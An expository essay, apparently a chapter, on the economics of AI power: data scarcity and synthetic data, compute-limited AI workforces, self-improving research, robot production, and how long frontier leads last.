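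## Data and methods: resources that can be copied

A government can deny another country chips because each chip can be in only one place. Many developers can use the same training data and methods at once, but whoever holds them may still be able to keep them secret.

In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2019) give the example of records from 10,000 cars that have driven 10,000 miles. Every firm working on self-driving cars could train its software on these records at the same time, as if every worker in the car industry could use all the industry's machines at once. They argue that firms may hoard such data anyway, for fear that sharing it would help a competitor replace them. Hoarding is also fairly easy, because a firm can encrypt a large dataset and monitor who uses it, whereas engineers who change jobs take their ideas with them.

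A limited supply of data doesn't necessarily give any one firm an advantage. Wikipedia has a limited amount of text, but every developer can copy all of it. Running out of public text could therefore slow everyone down without changing who is ahead. Private data can keep one firm ahead even while the total supply grows. For example, a car maker may collect more driving records every day that its competitors never see.

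### How much text is left

The best-known forecast, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), estimates that public text written by people is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition, though the figure could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate starts with the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index, which hold about 510 trillion tokens. Only 10–40% of web text is good enough to train on, but developers can train on the same text several times, which makes it worth up to about five times as much. If a fifth of the text is good enough and repetition triples its value, the result is about 300 trillion tokens.

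The largest training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If that growth continued, a single training run would use all the public text in about 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. The date could be earlier if developers trained small models on unusually large amounts of text, as many do because small models are cheaper to run.

A 2022 version of the forecast wrongly expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, mainly because it underestimated how useful filtered web pages and repeated text would be. The later forecast is harder to judge, since 2026 is only the start of its range and some leading developers don't publish the size of their training sets. If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year, the largest would have reached about 86 trillion tokens in 2026. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained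 on only 17 trillion. These came from a mix of 20 trillion tokens, for which the company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of *synthetic* data, meaning data that AI systems produce. If all of that went into the mix, fewer than 12 trillion tokens came from elsewhere, which is less than Llama 3 used.

One model can't show what the largest developers are doing, but *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also says that leading developers have gone from being short of compute to being short of data. These developers seem to have started replacing human text before using all of it.

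### Training on what models write

AI systems can write far more than people can. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing words at about half that rate in 2024.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested how much a new model can learn from text written by other models. They trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures and measured how well each predicted ordinary human text. When a third of the training text was web pages that another model had rewritten, the new model could reach the same accuracy five to ten times faster than with web pages alone. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training on the originals, and training only on textbooks that a model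 had written from scratch was worse. The largest models in the study had three billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and larger models tolerated a high share of synthetic text less well.

*It's All Training* (2026) reports a better result for purely synthetic text. The researchers used AI models to turn about 58,000 Wikipedia articles into questions, answers and reasoning, then trained a small model on this material. It scored 16–17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests than an otherwise identical model trained on about 17 passes through English Wikipedia, even after that model received extra training in answering questions. The model trained on synthetic text still did badly on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

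The two results don't necessarily conflict, because predicting ordinary text is a different test from answering questions. Also, the models that generated the synthetic text had learned from far more than Wikipedia, so the new model could pick up some of what they had learned. In that sense, synthetic data lets a developer reuse what an earlier model learned from human text, but doesn't fully replace that text.

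Doing this repeatedly has a well-known danger. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that models trained on their predecessors' output lose rare kinds of text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains why with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times, never get a 2, and then make a new die that matches those rolls, the new die can't produce a 2, and neither can any later die made from its rolls. Losing a number this way is likely, since ten rolls miss at least one of the six numbers about 73% of the time.

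However, if you keep the old rolls and add the new ones, no number that has appeared can vanish. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that many alarming studies assume developers throw away all earlier data at each step, which real developers have no reason to do. They also found eight different definitions of collapse in the literature, some of which conflict. In one of the original experiments, a small language model trained repeatedly on its own output got worse and then levelled off with an error measure 12.5–50% above where it had started, which not everyone would call collapse.

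Schaeffer and colleagues still take the loss of rare data seriously. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from rewritten web pages, but when they mixed in model-written textbooks, they did see the patterns that theories of model collapse predict. They tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so their results can't show what happens after many rounds.

### Checkable tasks, archives and recorded work

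Developers can avoid much of this problem when a computer can check the answers. In *reinforcement learning*, a system attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A wrong proof or a program that fails its tests scores badly, so errors don't build up as they can when a model imitates text. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned entirely from synthetic attempts at geometry problems. They were less sure the approach would work where answers are harder to check.

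Long tasks are also difficult, because a system that works on a project for a month may get only one score at the end, and it has to learn from that score which of its thousands of steps were mistakes. Where the approach works, it turns a shortage of data into a need for compute, because generating and checking millions of attempts takes a lot of chips. All developers can therefore produce more of this kind of data, but those with the most compute can produce the most.

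Developers can also buy text that isn't public. Semafor reported that OpenAI and Google had made licensing deals with platforms and publishers by 2024, and described such deals as an option for wealthy companies. The cost may exclude small developers, but a publisher can sell the same archive to several large ones, so the deals may not give any one of them an advantage.

But even the largest private archives would delay a shortage of text only briefly. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each held around a quadrillion tokens. Adding all of this to the indexed web would have postponed the shortage by about a year and a half, because demand was more than doubling every year. They doubted that developers would use much of it, since doing so would violate people's privacy and several competing companies own the data.

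Finally, developers can record people at work. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI expects systems to train on recordings of professionals doing their daily tasks. Other firms pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to label examples, and some build simulated offices, with an email inbox and a chat account, where an AI system can practise. These sources can supply skills that people rarely write down, but there is much less public evidence on how well they work than there is for synthetic text.

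### Data that only some people have

Some data remains scarce because running more computers can't produce it. An AI system can suggest a million new materials, but somebody has to make and test them to find out which ones work. Villalobos and colleagues think AI systems will eventually have to learn from real-world experiments to surpass human knowledge about the world. A company with many automated laboratories could therefore build a lead that others couldn't close by reading its papers, especially if it didn't publish its failures.

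Hospitals already hold enormous numbers of medical records but keep them separate. Jones and Tonetti imagine software that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs. If each hospital trains it only on its own patients, every version will be worse than one trained on patients from the whole country. A hospital may gain too little from selling its data to do so, even when patients everywhere would benefit. Jones and Tonetti suggest giving people ownership of their own data, so that each person can sell it to everyone who wants it. In their model, this works nearly as well as the best possible arrangement, even after allowing for privacy.

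Military records are an even clearer case. An army that has flown thousands of drones in combat has learned things about jamming and camouflage that a rival can't find on the internet. It has good reason to keep this data secret, and its government can legally punish anyone who leaks it.

Companies also collect logs from their own users. These could reinforce a lead, because a better product attracts more users, whose data improves it further. In a simple version of Jones and Tonetti's model, output per worker is proportional to the amount of data raised to a power η. If a firm uses only its own data, doubling its workforce multiplies output by 2^(1/(1−η)). If η is 0.1, output rises 2.16-fold, only 8% more than it would without the feedback. If η is 0.5, output quadruples.

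Measurements suggest that the feedback can be weak. Jones and Tonetti cite a study of Amazon by Bajari and colleagues, in which sales forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data. A firm with four times as much history would get only about twice the benefit. Having data on more products in a category didn't help much. They also cite Chiou and Tucker, who found little evidence that search engines made later searches much more accurate by keeping their logs for longer.

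Neither study was about language models. Chatbot users may bring rare problems that a smaller competitor never sees, and a few of these could be worth more than millions of ordinary requests. A study of internet search by Azevedo and colleagues similarly suggests that a few of the changes a search company tests may be far more valuable than the rest. We therefore can't assume that the company with the most users must pull ahead, or that its logs are nearly worthless.

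### How data on one task can automate another

Farboodi and colleagues apply the feedback loop to a whole economy. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Either way, doing the task produces data that makes machines better at it, so workers help train the machines that could replace them.

Data from one task can also help with others. A system that learns from emails may get better at writing advertisements and then start collecting data on advertising, which may help with a third task. The model's economy becomes fully automated if a chain of such links connects every task to every other. Without these links, the result depends on how easily customers can switch between the products of different tasks. If switching is hard, the economy still has to produce plenty from the tasks machines do badly, so data on those tasks builds up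 and machines eventually take them over. If switching is easy enough, production shifts towards tasks that machines already do well, and the others may never be automated. In that case wages grow without limit, whereas under full automation they stop growing.

Automation can be fast at first but is slow to finish. With no data links between tasks and a fixed amount of machinery, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls in proportion to

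t^(−η/(1−η))

where t is time and η measures how much machines gain from extra data. In the authors' illustrations η is 0.2, so the exponent is −1/4. Each halving of the human share then takes 15 times as long as everything that came before. If the share were 20% after ten years, it would reach 10% only after about 160. If η were 0.5, it would take 20 years.

Despite that slow finish, the model predicts that if the economy can invest in more machines, output will grow without limit within a finite time, as in Davidson's formula, while wages will still stagnate in the end. Both results assume that economic productivity rises in step with the statistical accuracy of AI models, which the authors call a substantial assumption.

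The model's most important omission for the concentration of power is ownership. It assumes that all firms benefit from a shared stock of data, and leaves out the case where one firm keeps the data to itself. If one company held most of the data on the tasks that were automated first, the same links could give it a head start in many other industries. With open access, data from one company's customers would also help its rivals.

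### Better methods and how they spread

Developers can also get more out of the same chips and data by improving their algorithms. The standard estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), with an uncertainty range of 1.3- to 6.3-fold. People often round this estimate to three-fold. A later estimate, which compares models by their scores on many tests, is about six-fold a year. Aaron Scher's estimate for 2023 to 2025 is much higher, at 16- to 60-fold a year.

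The estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Test scores also reflect later stages, such as reinforcement learning. Scher looked at the cheapest model that matches an earlier model's performance. Matching that performance is easier than reaching it first, because the later developer knows it is possible and can use the earlier model's answers for training.

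Suppose a rival has a ninth of the leader's training compute, and its compute doesn't grow. The table shows how long the rival would take to match the leader's present model through better methods alone.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to match the leader's present model |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 24 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 6 months |

The leader will have moved on by then. If both use the new methods, the leader keeps its nine-fold advantage in compute, so shared progress lets the rival match each of the leader's achievements later without making the two equal. The table also assumes that the rival acquires or invents new methods at a constant pace.

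A small developer can learn methods by reading published research. Kang and colleagues ran their experiments largely at Meta, used more than 100,000 hours of GPU time, and reported that about 30% was a good share of rewritten text in training data. A small developer can now use that figure for free. Methods also spread when people change jobs. By the time the paper appeared, one author was at the chip company Cerebras and another was an independent consultant. Many companies have stopped publishing, but employees who leave still take what they know with them.

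Rivals can also imitate a model by training their own on its answers, which is called *distillation*. *It's All Training* notes that developers have added text from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to their training data. Distillation can pass on some of what a model learned from private data, even if the data never leaves the company. It can also pass on the model's mistakes, and it needs compute.

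A leader could prevent most imitation by keeping its best model to itself, but it would then give up the income from selling access and the data from its users, both of which it might need to stay ahead. Davidson described the same choice for a country deciding whether to export its robots, although a rival can copy a model's answers much faster than it can build a factory.

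## Automated labour: how many workers can be run, and what still limits them

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and whoever has the file can copy it, just as they can copy data or methods. Training a doctor takes about ten years, and training a second takes another ten. An AI system that could do a doctor's work might cost billions to train, but further copies would need no training. This makes the skill non-rival, but the work is still rival because every copy needs chips to run on, and computing power used by one copy isn't available to the others.

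### How many copies the chips can run

We can estimate the size of an AI workforce by dividing the available compute by the amount each worker uses:

copies = usable operations per second ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per worker)

A model performs about two operations per token for every parameter (adjustable number) it uses. If it uses 100 billion parameters, each token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations. An AI worker producing 50 tokens a second therefore needs about 10^13 operations per second, and a company with 3 × 10^20 usable operations per second can run about 30 million of them.

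A chip's usable speed is lower than its theoretical speed because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that chips running AI models reach only 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed. At 10%, the company in this example would need about 1.5 million H100s, slightly fewer than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

If the company switches to a model ten times larger, the same chips can run only 3 million workers. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, it would take two and a half years to get back to 30 million. The larger model may still be the better choice if it can do work that no number of smaller ones could.

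An owner can also run fewer workers at higher speed. Epoch AI puts human thinking at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so an AI worker producing 50 tokens a second thinks about six times as fast as a person. AI 2027 forecasts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its compute. Those copies could do as much thinking as 50 million people in the same time, but they would finish a project sooner than 50 million people if each step depended on the last.

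The formula leaves out memory, which is often the tighter limit. To produce a token, a system has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with a record of all the text the worker is dealing with. Serving many workers together is efficient because the system can read the parameters once for all of them. In the model behind Epoch AI's estimate of the compute crunch, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips benefits from extra users up to about 870 if each has 8,000 tokens of text, but only up to about 130 if each has 25,000. All of the world's Blackwell chips together would produce between 500 million tokens a second on tasks with very long texts and 20 billion on short tasks. At 50 tokens a second per worker, that would support 10 million workers on the long tasks or 400 million on the short ones.

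A token from a model may also be worth less than a token of human thought. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced 19 trillion tokens a day in about September 2025. At 240,000 tokens per person a day, that would equal about 80 million workers. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

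Estimates based on the brain give much smaller numbers. At Restrepo's estimate of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, the same chips could replace about 100 to 12,000 people. If AI systems could eventually do every job as cheaply as they do today's software tasks, the labour share would fall years earlier than his figures suggest.

By October 2026, Epoch AI had written that the chips companies are installing could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. These counts apply only to tasks the systems can do, so seven million AI workers that can't do most jobs are not equivalent to seven million employees. They could still matter in a single field, such as AI research. Epoch AI puts the staff of the leading AI developers at around 10,000, so the developers' AI workers could greatly outnumber the people doing AI research.

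### What these workers can do

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this *time horizon* at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late that year. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days.

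METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Earlier figures also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR introduced a larger set in January 2026, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The change of tasks alone shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131. A correction in March then reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

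Results for the same model can differ considerably between tests. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the model rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own in MirrorCode, a benchmark listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI counts this among coding tasks that take weeks. Rebuilding an existing program is unusually well defined, since the original shows what the copy should do. A week of a person's work may include finding out what the customer wants, which is harder to put in a benchmark.

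For work inside AI companies, we mostly have to rely on the companies' own reports. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much Claude had led.

OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Tunguz, an investor who discussed the announcement, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help. OpenAI also expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest. Epoch AI said in October that AI could "not yet" automate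 AI research.

### Why twice the code isn't twice the software

The best evidence from an ordinary workplace comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The measure of productivity was the number of *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 to 44 pull requests a month.

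Some of that increase may have had other causes. The researchers' preferred estimate of the gain from AI was 46%, based on comparing developers with their own past output and with colleagues in the same month. Two more cautious methods put the average effect at about 14% and 18%, and neither result was clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with experience. But they regard the company's results as an upper bound for other companies, because it had no limit on AI spending. In older parts of the code, the estimated gain was 12%.

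The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request nearly doubled in size, and developers produced more new features and bug fixes. But the total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI system reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, but this measure wouldn't detect code that works now and will be hard to maintain.

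A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found a similar problem later in the production process. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Writing code is one step in making software that people use. If coding takes a third of the total time, making it instantaneous makes the whole process only 1.5 times as fast, unless the other steps change too.

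More copies can't always remove such delays. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a July 2026 report on limits to parallel work, which could slow progress even with millions of virtual researchers. Suppose a project takes one worker 100 days, and 90 days of the work can be split among any number of workers, but the other ten days consist of steps that must be done in sequence. A million workers would finish in slightly over ten days, and ten million would be hardly any faster. Faster workers would help, unless the delay came from an experiment that takes a fixed time to run.

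### Would automated research accelerate itself?

AI research could be an exception to these limits, because its product is better AI. An improved method makes a model more capable, and the model can then help find the next improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed the same. Their condition is

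return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better methods > 1

Each factor is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The product has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the one before. If a doubling improves the AI researchers enough to raise total effort by 60%, the next one takes 25% longer, and progress slows. If it raises effort by 150%, the next one takes 20% less time, and progress accelerates.

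Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They estimate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. They put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on what AI engineers report about how much the tools help them. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold increase in productivity, and 15% to a fourfold one. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the 9% has been rising, so they don't rule out that it could reach 15% soon.

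The loop could also start and then stall. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, training would still use half as much as before. Experiments might still need more chips than the company has, or people might remain better at judging which ideas to pursue. AI could also get much better at improving AI, where a computer can often check the result, without improving as quickly at running a hospital. The company would then have a very strong research department but no comparable advantage in the rest of the economy.

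### What a token costs and what a finished task costs

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to less than $0.50 in early 2026. But the cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens it takes. If the price per token halves and the task takes five times as many tokens, the task costs two and a half times as much.

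Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling, adjusted for quality, differ widely. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a range of about 10% to 59%, and no fall in the last six months of that period.

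The two studies cover different periods and different parts of the market. The first tracks the price of the cheapest model with a given level of capability, while the second tracks prices across all models. The decline Zhu found came entirely from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, because companies rarely cut the prices of existing models by much. Someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model therefore saves far more than someone who keeps using the same one.

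Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of completing a task has been falling thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data don't establish any decline in quality-adjusted cost per task. But they can't refute the thirteenfold estimate either, because they use token counts from summer 2026 for every earlier month and include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data.

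Meanwhile, the most capable models have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running them on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are getting larger and reasoning for longer. At the software company, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

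This could mean that automation will become unaffordable, or just that people are giving AI harder tasks. A post on Redwood Research's blog argues for the second explanation. Current models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks at the edge of their ability, which they complete half the time, and this percentage hasn't risen as those tasks have become longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, agrees with him that harder tasks often need more steps. These tasks may therefore stay expensive until models or chips become more efficient.

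The Redwood argument is mostly convincing about the cost of computing, but an AI system that fails half the time also needs supervision. Suppose an engineer earns $75 an hour and an AI system can attempt an hour of her work for $2.25. If she spends 20 minutes checking the result, the check costs $25, about eleven times as much as the attempt. More reliable models or skipping the check would reduce the total far more than cheaper tokens would.

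### Workers with bodies

Most of the world's work still needs hands. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated that humanoid robots cost about $100,000 each, that companies made perhaps 10,000 a year, and that the robots barely had the dexterity of a toddler. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Tesla planned to build 5,000 in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, while Bank of America expected worldwide shipments of 18,000 in 2025. These were plans and forecasts, and robot companies have a reason to be optimistic. Agility Robotics had a factory that could build more than 10,000 robots a year but expected to ship only hundreds in 2025, so factory space wasn't what limited its shipments at that point.

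That would change if robots became good enough to do most manual work. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines how long factories would take to build and how many components suppliers could provide. Costs should fall as production grows, but nobody knows how quickly. Increasing production from 10,000 to 10 million robots a year takes ten doublings. After that, a robot that initially cost $100,000 would cost about $11,000 if each doubling cut the cost by 20%, as happened with solar energy, but $60,000 if each cut it by only 5%.

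Robots would also need compute. If each one used as much as the office worker in the first example, a billion robots would need 10^22 usable operations per second. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, running at 10% of their theoretical speed, could provide less than half of that.

Production could grow much faster if robots built the robots and the factories. Davidson and Hadshar call this an *industrial explosion*, in an essay of that name. They expect AI systems to begin by directing human workers, then to run factories without people, and eventually to build things atom by atom. They estimate that, with today's physical technology, automated factories could double in number about once a year. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for a doubling time of a week. Growing from 100,000 robots to a billion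 takes about 13 doublings, which would take about 13 years if the number doubled every year and about three months if it doubled every week.

I find the weekly figure hard to believe for anything like present-day industry, because the slowest part of the supply chain limits growth, as it does for chips, and here the supply chain includes mines and power stations. Even annual doubling assumes that robots can already do nearly all the work, including repairing each other.

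AI will probably become good at thinking before there are enough robots to do physical work. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect feedback loops to have different delays. Better software can spread to existing chips at once, whereas new factories take years to build. Until those factories exist, workers and heavily industrialised countries would keep some power over the owners of AI. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race.

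### A workforce that nobody has to persuade

Anyone with enough compute can start a million copies of a model and give them all the same instructions. An employer would normally have to find, pay and retain that many workers. A government could use the copies to read everyone's messages, which once required an enormous number of willing informers and clerks.

This workforce can also change jobs immediately. Suppose a company has enough compute for 30 million workers, and normally rents 27 million to customers and keeps 3 million for its own projects. In an emergency, it could take back the rented workers and have all 30 million by the next day, though it would lose the income and its customers would probably sue. A regulator that looked only at the 3 million would miss most of the company's capacity to mobilise.

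Other owners of compute can do the same. One actor's AI workforce can therefore grow without shrinking anyone else's, except in a contest too short for anyone to build more chips.

People who review code or repair machines still have some leverage, but they may lose it without anyone planning this, as *Gradual Disempowerment* warned. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI took over checks that human reviewers no longer had time to do, and by the end of the study period almost a third of pull requests had no human review.

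## Competition and expert judgement: do leads in AI last?

How much power an AI workforce gives its owner depends partly on how soon others can run one that is just as good. Recently, rivals have caught up in months rather than years. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall measure of what language models can do, for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

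### What first place means

The index combines many benchmarks into one score. Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, so the method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, much as an examiner might compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

Some of the leads were tiny. In Epoch AI's table from July 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, with 90% intervals of 158–170 and 158–169. Some of that uncertainty may affect both models equally, so their order could be a little more certain than it looks from the intervals. The order also changes when new test results come in. In Epoch AI's scores from about a month earlier, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of two strong models that had come out two weeks before it, but in the July scores it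 was behind both.

The 17 changes also appear to include cases in which a company's new model overtook its own earlier one. On the July scores, OpenAI's models seem to have led from December 2025 until at least mid-June 2026, although OpenAI replaced its own best model three times in that period. A company can therefore stay ahead much longer than any one of its models.

A lead on the index matters if the company can use it to win something that others can't easily win back, such as a long government contract. Scoring three points higher than a rival doesn't by itself give a company chips, votes or power over anyone, and customers may not notice the difference. Even if no company stays in first place, the few that take turns there may together be gaining power over everyone else.

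### How far behind the open models are

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, and its developer can't take it back once it's published. The lag between these models and the best closed ones therefore limits how long a company can be the only source of a capability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the index. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI was three months and 7 points, so the gap hasn't been closing.

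The gap between open and closed models may also be wider than four months suggests. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points would take almost seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of whether AI can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs, on which the open models were about seven months behind. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, argues that a similar index from another organisation misses part of the closed models' advantage. The newsletter expects open models to stay close in coding, where developers have plenty of public code and can check answers automatically, but to remain in "perpetual catch-up" overall, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

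Catching up takes much less computing power than leading. DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored almost the same as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that V4 Pro used about a seventh of GPT-5's training compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

### Why diminishing returns help followers

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders even if the leaders' spending keeps growing exponentially. Their argument is about *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. They use a standard estimate of how loss falls with effective training compute, C:

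loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

More compute can't remove the 1.7, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Halving the rest takes almost 90 times as much compute.

Suppose two developers each start by spending $1,000 on a model. The follower never raises its budget, but the same money buys more each year because chips improve 1.4-fold and algorithms 2.8-fold. The leader gets the same improvements and also increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. The table shows how far the loss is above 1.7.

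| Year | Leader's spending on a model | Follower's excess loss | Leader's excess loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years. It then shrinks, because the leader has almost no excess loss left to remove while the follower still has plenty. By year 20 the leader would be spending all of today's world output on one model, so its budget would have to stop growing long before then. Its lead would still shrink, because both developers would still be approaching the same limit.

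The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap would take about ten years to reach its peak. The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models in a fixed price range had quickly approached the best scores overall. But the gap between models of a fixed size and the best models seemed constant or growing, though they call those data inconclusive.

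The practical value of a gap in loss is also hard to judge. By a formula in the same paper, an ideal observer with a 5% error rate would need about 13 tokens of text to tell which model was better when the gap was 0.20, and about 30 tokens, or a couple of sentences, when it was 0.09. So after ten years the follower would have caught up a great deal, but the leader's model would still be noticeably better to an ideal observer.

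### When a small gap is enough

Gundlach and colleagues accept that their argument might fail where AI systems compete directly, or where they learn from their own attempts at a task instead of from a fixed body of human text. The three of them and two co-authors take this further in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), showing that the same two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another.

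Suppose that the follower's AI makes a mistake in 1% of the steps of a task and the leader's in 0.1%, and that one mistake ruins the task. On a ten-step task, the follower succeeds 90% of the time and the leader 99%. Some years later, the error rates have fallen to 0.1% and 0.001%. The success rates are now 99% and 99.99%, so most customers would be happy with either. But the leader's advantage on long tasks has grown. The longest task each AI could finish half the time used to be 69 steps for the follower and 693 for the leader, or ten times as long. Now it is 693 steps for the follower and about 69,000 for the leader, or a hundred times as long.

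Fogelson and colleagues call a measure *meek* if the gap between two developers eventually vanishes and *mighty* if it doesn't. Every measure with a ceiling is meek, because both developers end up close to the ceiling. Most of the measures they discuss without a ceiling are mighty. For instance, if capability rises with the logarithm of compute, exponential growth in spending makes the gap grow forever. A measure without a ceiling would be meek only if capability grew extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

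Meek measures mostly describe *power to*. A developer with a small budget can eventually build an AI that diagnoses a disease, or one that helps somebody make a dangerous pathogen, because the task doesn't get harder when others improve. Export controls can delay such capabilities but not prevent them permanently. *Power over* others more often depends on mighty measures. The strongest chess programs no longer have a useful advantage against people, because even a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, but they still have one against each other. In a winner-takes-all contest, which has the most decisive kind of contest function, a leader with a tiny margin could win every time, as when a government contract goes to the best model.

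The convergence argument also depends on better algorithms reaching everybody. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a leader may keep some of its methods secret, but that followers would still catch up on meek measures in the long run if any shared progress continued. They are right, but the long run could be too late. If a company's AI could speed up the company's research, a lead of a few months might grow before diminishing returns shrank it.

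### Will a few firms take the market?

INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of a working paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, describes a very competitive market in October 2024. Fourteen companies had models better than the original GPT-4. OpenAI had cut the price of its models' output by 92%, and some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their running costs.

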